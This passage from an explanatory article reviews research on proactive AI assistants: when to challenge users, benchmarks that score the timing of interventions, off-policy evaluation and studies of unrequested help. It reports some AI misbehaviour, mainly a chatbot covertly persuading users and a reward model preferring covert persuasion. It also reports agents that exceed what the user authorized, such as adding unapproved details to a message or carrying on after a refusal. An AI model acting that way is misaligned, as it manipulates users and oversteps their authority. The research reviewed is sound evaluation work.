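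Such instructions can also produce hedging. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), an instruction against sycophancy made models less likely to switch from a correct answer to a wrong one in response to a user's false belief, by up to 6.5 percentage points. But with reasoning switched off, the instruction also turned about 21% of Doubao's correct answers and 22% of DeepSeek's into expressions of uncertainty. This was less common with reasoning on. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) likewise finds that the trade-off between abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones depends on how much the model may write before it answers. An assistant should probably reason about an objection before deciding whether to hold its position.

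*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) trains this judgement more directly. The model answers a question, argues against its own answer and then decides whether the objection is valid. Its reward depends on whether the final answer is right, so it loses reward if it gives up a correct answer or rejects a valid objection. The training leaves out questions on which an objection would be pointless. The trained model kept its advantage when tested with challengers that were not used in training. However, the method requires questions with known answers, which excludes most of a user's plans.

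### When a challenge becomes persuasion

A system that learns when to challenge may learn to persuade instead, especially if its reward counts how often users change their minds. Suppose the student with 20 wrong claims out of 100 gives in to 60% of challenges, whether or not the claim is right. An assistant that challenges every claim changes the student's mind 60 times, correcting 12 mistakes but talking the student out of 48 correct claims. The better assistant described earlier, which challenges 16 wrong claims and 8 right ones, changes the student's mind about 14 times, so it would earn less under a reward for changed minds. If each corrected mistake instead scored 1 and each abandoned correct claim −1, the first assistant would score −36 and the second about 5.

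*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared covert and open argument in a field experiment with 3,160 registered US voters. After using a specially built chatbot for four weeks, one group spent eight weeks with a version that covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. The others kept the unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

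| | Shift in attitude, in standard deviations (95% confidence interval) | Shift in support for a specific proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) | 21 percentage points |

The open conversation moved both supporters and opponents towards the other side. A chatbot can therefore change people's minds whichever side it takes, and a change of mind doesn't show that the challenge was warranted. The small effect of covert persuasion gives some reassurance, but less for a writing assistant, because universal basic income never came up for 40% of the covert group, while the student's assistant always has the student's claims in front of it. In another part of the study, people had to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. Their attitudes shifted by 0.17 standard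 deviations compared with people who got a balanced account, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

People in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, so their ratings reflected some of the manipulation. But the reward model that Velez and colleagues used as a stand-in for users' preferences scored the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher than openly persuasive replies to the same messages. Training on approval could therefore favour covert persuasion over an honest objection.

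An open challenge at least gives the student a reason they can examine and reject. For factual claims, a developer can also reward accuracy in both directions, as in the example above. Plans seldom have a correct answer to check against, so whether the user gives in should not count towards the reward.

No published study appears to have used randomized data to learn when to challenge users. The closest work, *Frictive Policy Optimization for LLMs* (2026), proposes several ways to train a model to decide when to answer, clarify, refuse or defer, based on how risky it is to rely on what the model and the user currently believe. Those choices don't include contesting a user's claim. The rule that the student's assistant should wait until the end of a section before objecting to "raises" is therefore still a guess. A trial that randomized challenges could test it.

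## Evaluating an assistant's initiative

Few developers have run a trial like that. Most evaluations of an assistant's initiative use a benchmark, a fixed set of situations in which someone has labelled the moments when the assistant should send a message. It scores well if it speaks at those moments and stays silent at the others.

### Scoring each moment

An assistant can speak when nothing calls for a message, or stay silent when something does. Li, Pan and Wang (2026), in *PROEVENT*, measure the two mistakes separately:

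false detection rate = moments when the assistant acted without need / all moments without need

missed need rate = moments when the assistant failed to act despite a need / all moments with a need

An invented log of the student's first 50 minutes shows how they work.

| Minute | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student needs a message | no | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
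| Assistant sends one | no | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |

The assistant sends a message at two of the seven moments when the student needs none, so its false detection rate is 2/7, or 29%. It misses one of the student's three needs, so its missed need rate is 1/3, or 33%. Neither rate is enough on its own to evaluate an assistant, because one that never spoke would have a false detection rate of 0% but a missed need rate of 100%.

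The student would probably notice a third figure, the share of unnecessary messages, which is 2 out of 4. This share can be high even when the false detection rate is low, because most moments don't call for a message. The sensitive pause detector from the student's two-hour session had a false detection rate of 25%, but 5 of its 8 messages were unnecessary. ProActor's false-trigger rate is also a share of actions, so it isn't comparable with ProEvent's rate.

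In ProEvent, an assistant reads a user's chats and keeps their timetable up to date by adding, changing or deleting events. Most models acted far too often. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed the timetable at 96.5% of the moments when it should have left it alone (its false detection rate) and missed 21.9% of the changes it should have made. GPT-5.1 had the lowest false detection rate of the models, at 24.0%. People had a false detection rate of 0% and missed 1.6% of the needed changes.

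Prompts made a large difference. With a prompt that encouraged initiative, DeepSeek-V3.2 missed only 1.4% of the needs, but its false detection rate was 96.9%. With a prompt to first consider whether any action was necessary, the false detection rate fell to 26.5% or 40.8% (the paper gives both figures).

Small errors also add up over a conversation. GPT-5.1 ended with 57.3% of events correct but only 26.7% of whole timetables, compared with 90.5% for people. When a user called Jerry wrote that he would not attend an event, GPT-5.1 removed him from the list of participants but left the event in his timetable. It also missed indirect instructions such as "invite the same people". Li and colleagues acknowledge that the chats, which a language model wrote, are more structured and repetitive than real ones.

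*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that operate an Android phone. The agent gets the time, the place and a log of the user's past behaviour, and can act, ask for confirmation or stay silent. The right choice depends on which of four simulated users owns the phone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best at acting when it should (70.8% of cases). Qwen3.5-397B was the best at staying silent when it should (73.7%), but acted in only 31.8% of the cases that called for it. The published rates imply that Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 20 of the 64 tasks that came without instructions. In 12 of these it intervened without good reason, in 4 it failed to intervene, in 3 it made mistakes in operating the phone, and in 1 it carried on after the user had refused.

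Voice assistants also tend to speak when they should stay silent. In a test reported in *From Reactive to Proactive* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026), Step-Audio-R1 did so at 87% of such moments. Letting it reason first cut this to 29%, but the share of needs it missed rose from 6% to 12%.

*HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models as agents that follow events in a simulated person's email, calendar, chats and wallet. The agents can search files and databases before deciding whether to step in. Twenty human annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models. A response was acceptable if it gave useful help at a suitable time and within the user's authority, or if the agent was right to do nothing. The table shows six of the models, and each figure is a share of all that model's responses.

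| Model | Did nothing | Wrongly did nothing | Too early | Too much | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.1% | 7.4% | 10.5% | 7.0% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.8% | 6.8% | 10.9% | 8.4% | 69.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.6% | 0.9% | 21.4% | 14.6% | 65.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 25.4% | 19.8% | 55.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.5% | 0.1% | 26.3% | 14.8% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.6% | 9.6% | 22.5% | 11.8% | 41.5% |

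Across the ten models, 61% of the rejected responses came too early or did too much. The two best models held back far more often than the third-best. But holding back isn't enough. Qwen3.5-9B did nothing 21% of the time, and it should have acted in nearly half of those cases.

A comparison of two Gemini models shows why a benchmark has to give credit for silence. At the same 623 moments, Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened 28.9 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. It scored 5.9 points higher on acceptable interventions but 20.7 points lower on acceptable silences. A benchmark that counted only good interventions would have ranked Pro above Flash, even though Flash was the better model.

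Good timing doesn't guarantee an acceptable response either. Among well-timed responses that annotators rejected, reminders usually offered too little help, while actions usually went too far. In one scenario, the user had authorized a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Claude Opus 5.5 found this restriction but added a name, a location and a request for Saturday morning to the message.

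### Several right moments

A useful remark can fit at several points in a conversation. In October 2026, Wang, Yu and colleagues published *When Should AI Chime In?*, which introduced PITCH, a benchmark based on the judgements of people who took part in the conversations. In text chats of two to four people, 89 participants discussed a research topic or planned a trip or event. Afterwards they wrote 384 factual messages that an assistant could have contributed. For each message, the members of the group separately marked the best turn and the range of acceptable turns, or said that the message should not appear at all.

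Everyone in the group chose the same best turn for only 30% of the messages, but for 77% at least one turn was acceptable to everyone. A participant's best turn matched another group member's 41% of the time and fell within that member's acceptable range 76% of the time. If a benchmark accepted only one participant's best turn as correct, someone else from the same conversation would score about 41%, so a model with a similar score might have excellent timing.

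Scoring that allows only one correct moment for each need can also count one sensible message as two mistakes. In the student's log, the assistant missed a need at minute 30 and sent an unnecessary message at minute 35. If the student would have welcomed that message at either time, the assistant met all three needs, and only its message at minute 10 was unnecessary. The missed need rate then falls from 33% to 0% and the false detection rate from 29% to 17%, although the assistant did the same things.

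A benchmark is easier when it accepts several moments as correct, so it should also report how well random timing does. PITCH gives these results for 15 models, some tested both with and without extended reasoning.

| | Someone's best turn | Someone's acceptable range | Everyone's acceptable range, where one exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models deciding live | 19.0% | 50.5% | 24.2% |
| Models deciding five turns later | 22.4% | 52.2% | 27.8% |
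| Models given the whole conversation | 57.8% | 92.7% | 73.3% |
| People from outside the group deciding live | 23.7% | 53.7% | 33.2% |
| Random turn | 3.7% | 25.5% | 7.6% |

Models are good at placing a message when they are given the whole conversation, but a real assistant has to decide live. When models decided live, 46% of their messages came before anyone's acceptable range had begun, and only 1% came after every range had ended. Of the models' explanations for speaking, 93% gave only the message's relevance as a reason, and 0.14% considered waiting. Outsiders were also too early 40% of the time, so the task itself accounts for much of the difficulty. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, matched someone's best turn 32.8% of the time, which is better than the outsiders' average.

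PITCH still measures agreement with people's judgements about a conversation that took place without the message. Wang and colleagues point out that these judgements can't show whether the message would have improved the discussion, since it might have changed what people said next. In the student's log, every annotator might agree that the assistant should send a message at minute 15, and it would get full marks for doing so even if the student would have solved the problem alone by minute 20. HALO can't measure whether a user who welcomed one reminder would be annoyed by the fifth, because it resets the simulated apps before each decision.

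### Estimating how a new policy would have done

To find out whether speaking helps, researchers need outcomes. If an assistant has randomized some of its choices, they can use its records to estimate how a different policy would have done, which is called *off-policy evaluation*. The simplest method is *inverse probability weighting*:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ [ π(Aᵢ | Sᵢ) / pᵢ ] · Yᵢ

Here π is the new policy and n is the number of recorded moments. At moment i, Sᵢ is the student's state, Aᵢ is what the assistant did, pᵢ is the probability of that choice, and Yᵢ is the outcome, 1 for progress and 0 for none. If the new policy always makes the same choice in a given state, moments when the assistant chose differently from the new policy get a weight of 0. The others get a weight of 1/pᵢ, so choices that were rare in the trial get more weight, as in the analysis of a micro-randomized trial.

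We can use the stuck and steady moments from the earlier example as data. The assistant spoke with probability 0.8 at each of 100 stuck moments and 0.2 at each of 100 steady ones, so the weights are 1/0.8 = 1.25 and 1/0.2 = 5.

| New policy | Stuck moments | Steady moments | Estimated success rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speak only when stuck | 32 successes × 1.25 = 40 | 56 × 1.25 = 70 | 110/200 = 0.55 | 0.04 |
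| Always speak | 32 × 1.25 = 40 | 12 × 5 = 60 | 100/200 = 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Never speak | 4 × 5 = 20 | 56 × 1.25 = 70 | 90/200 = 0.45 | 0.06 |

The trial's own policy succeeded 104 times out of 200, a rate of 0.52, so speaking only when the student is stuck looks like a small improvement. The estimate for always speaking is the least certain, because it uses 20 messages at steady moments to represent 100. Chance could easily have produced this ranking, since the trial had only 200 moments. The standard errors would be a tenth as large with 20,000.

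These estimates depend on four conditions, one of which is that the assistant recorded its probabilities. If the record were lost and an analyst assumed the assistant had tossed a fair coin every time, all the weights would be 2. The estimates would then be 0.88 for speaking only when stuck, 0.44 for always speaking and 0.60 for never speaking, so never speaking would rank above always speaking.

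The assistant must also have logged when it stayed silent and what happened next, because a log of sent messages doesn't record how the student does without one. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* recommends storing the messages an assistant considered but withheld, so that reviewers can judge them using only the information available at the time. It also recommends sampling periods when the assistant had nothing to suggest, because the evaluation would otherwise miss needs that the assistant failed to notice. A developer can collect such data before launch by running the assistant in "shadow mode", where it makes decisions but shows nothing. However, the developer can't measure the effect of messages this way, since nobody receives them.

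The third condition is that the trial tried every option the new policy would use, which *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings* (2022) calls common support. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) proves that the estimate otherwise falls short by exactly the reward that the untried options would have earned. If the assistant had never spoken at steady moments, the estimate for always speaking would be 0.20 instead of 0.50, however much data the trial collected. The missing 0.30 is the 0.6 success rate of messages at steady moments multiplied by 0.5, the share of moments that are steady.

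Finally, the method assumes no carryover between moments. If messages at stuck moments teach the student something, a new policy will change how often the student gets stuck, and the estimate won't include that change. Researchers can instead weight whole sessions by multiplying the weights of all 24 decision points. But only about 1 in 212 sessions (0.8²⁴) would happen to follow the new rule throughout, so they would need a very large number of sessions. Qian's distal effects include later consequences, but only those of changing one decision.

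Off-policy evaluation is also much easier for intervention types than for whole replies. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (2024) points out that the estimate can become very noisy when the old and new policies differ a lot, and two language models nearly always do. If a new model makes each of the 100 tokens in a logged reply 5% more likely, that reply gets a weight of about 130. If the assistant randomizes among four intervention types with probabilities of at least 0.2 and the same model writes the messages, no weight exceeds 5.

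### Simulated users

Developers often test assistants with language models playing the users, because trials with people are slow and expensive. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested how realistic these simulated users are. They had 451 people play customers in 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 language models playing the same customers and dealing with the same agent. On an index from 0 to 100 that combines behaviour, task success and ratings, the best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

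The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their details at once, seldom seemed unsure, and quietly changed course when the agent made a mistake, whereas people objected. This made the tasks easier, so agents succeeded more often than they did with people. The simulated customers also rated the agents too generously. GPT-5.1's overall ratings, for instance, were too high by 18% of the scale. More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically. The human participants were also playing assigned roles, and customers with their own money at stake may be even less patient.

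Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. The simulated users were worst at standing in for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

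More detailed instructions can make simulated users more realistic. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), simulated users given a profile of a person's background and writing style rated assistants much as people did, with a rank correlation of about 0.7 in both maths tutoring and document writing. That is good enough to narrow down a list of candidate assistants.

Simulated users aren't a good enough basis for deciding how often an assistant may interrupt. In all three studies, the users were working with the assistant on a task, so they could hardly ignore it or mute it permanently. A simulated student who reads every message would make an interruption every five minutes seem harmless. A designer could program the student to mute the assistant after three bad messages, but the evaluation would then depend on the designer's guess about how much people tolerate. The same problem affects training, since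 many assistants that ask questions learned to do so from simulated users.

### What unrequested help did for people

*Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (Kotalwar, Purkayastha and colleagues, October 2026) reports a randomized study that measured what people could do afterwards without the assistant. For 35 minutes, 117 adults solved calculus problems on paper with a tutor based on GPT-5.6 Sol. The first group's tutor only answered typed questions. The second group's tutor could also see the paper through a phone camera when it answered. The third group's tutor watched the paper throughout and could speak first. Comparing the last two groups isolates the effect of initiative.

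The proactive tutor checked the page 5,047 times and decided to wait after 96% of those checks. It sent 167 unrequested messages to 32 of the 40 people in its group. Of these messages, 157 pointed out a visible error, and the other ten offered help to someone who had been stuck on the same step for a while.

| Tutor | Score on the unaided test (out of 9, adjusted for the first test) |
|---|---|
| Answers typed questions only | 4.68 |
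| Also sees the paper when answering | 4.22 |
| Also watches and can speak first | 4.88 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The study could not distinguish differences of less than about 0.9 points from zero, so the 0.66 points between the last two groups could reflect a useful benefit or none. People who knew little calculus at the start may have gained more from the proactive tutor. For someone who scored 1 point on the first test, the estimated advantage was 1.08 points (95% confidence interval −0.18 to 2.35), but the researchers chose this analysis only after seeing the results. Scores rose in all three groups, from 3.3 to 4.6 on average. Nobody practised without a tutor, so it is unclear how much of that rise came from tutoring.

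People liked the unrequested help more than its effect on their scores would suggest. Those who received it rated it 5.5 out of 7 for supporting their progress and only 2.5 for interrupting their work. Twelve of the 40 participants wanted the tutor to take the initiative more often, and 11 of those 12 had received unrequested messages. One participant wanted the tutor to challenge but not answer without being asked, saying it should "only point out mistakes unprompted" and leave the next step to the learner.

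Kotalwar and colleagues also logged every decision to wait, which few studies do. But the tutor always acted on its decisions, so we can't tell from the log whether more messages would have helped. If it had stayed silent on a random fifth of the problems it would otherwise have raised, the researchers would have had about 37 silences to compare with its messages. That is too few for a firm conclusion, but a tutor with thousands of users would collect enough within days.

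Studies of programming have found clearer immediate benefits. In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned programmers to different versions of an assistant that watched their code and sent suggestions in a chat window. Each suggestion appeared as a one-line summary that the programmer could open or ignore. Programmers completed 12 to 18% more tasks with the proactive versions than with an ordinary chat assistant.

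More frequent suggestions also raised productivity, but participants liked them less. According to *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, which reports on 65 participants in all, 90% preferred the version that adapted to what the programmer was doing to the ordinary assistant, but only 47% preferred the more persistent version to the ordinary one. Counting only completed tasks would have missed a strong reason for people to switch the assistant off. In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025) similarly found that proactive help made 18 programmers more efficient but disrupted their work. The disruption was smaller when the assistant showed where it was working and what it was doing.

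In these comparisons, people with a proactive assistant also get more help, or different help. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) suggests that initiative may matter even when the help is the same, because unrequested help can threaten a person's positive view of themselves. Its first experiment varied whether people had requested the help and whether it came from an AI or a human. The second also compared offering help with giving it immediately. A trial of the student's assistant could likewise give one student an explanation on request and another the same explanation unprompted.

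### Immediate and lasting outcomes

Finishing more tasks with an assistant doesn't mean that a person has learned to do them. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that students with access to AI learned more in the same amount of time, as measured by unaided tests immediately afterwards and a week later. It also cites an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a later unaided test. An assistant's developer therefore can't assume that a gain during the session will last, or that it will come at the expense of learning.

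How people use the help may explain part of the difference. In two problem-solving studies, *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that people who kept thinking for themselves while using AI did better afterwards without it. The studies can't show that this caused the better performance, since abler people may be more inclined to keep thinking for themselves.

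None of this research was designed to test unrequested help. Kotalwar and colleagues gave their unaided test right after the session, and Chen and colleagues counted tasks that programmers completed with the assistant running. Neither study measured what people could do a month later, which matters most for the student.

### What an evaluation should report

A sound evaluation would keep the following measurements separate, because in a combined score, faster progress during the session could hide worse work at the end of term.

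| Measurement | For the student's assistant |
|---|---|
| Opportunities | How many decision points there were, at how many the student was available, how often the assistant chose each type, and which messages it drafted but withheld |
| Timing errors | The false detection and missed need rates for live decisions, with several acceptable moments where people disagree, next to the scores of random timing and of people |
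| Immediate effect | How much each type changes the chance of progress within ten minutes compared with silence, from randomized choices with recorded probabilities, at stuck and steady moments separately |
| Burden | How many messages the student dismisses, the attention cost of questions, and how many students mute the assistant or stop using it |
| Unaided performance | How well students write up a new data set alone at the end of term and again some weeks later, compared with students randomly assigned an assistant that only replies |
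| Differences between people | The same results for beginners and for students who already know some statistics |
| Adaptation | Whether the version that learns from the student's reactions makes better choices than a frozen copy at the same later decision points |
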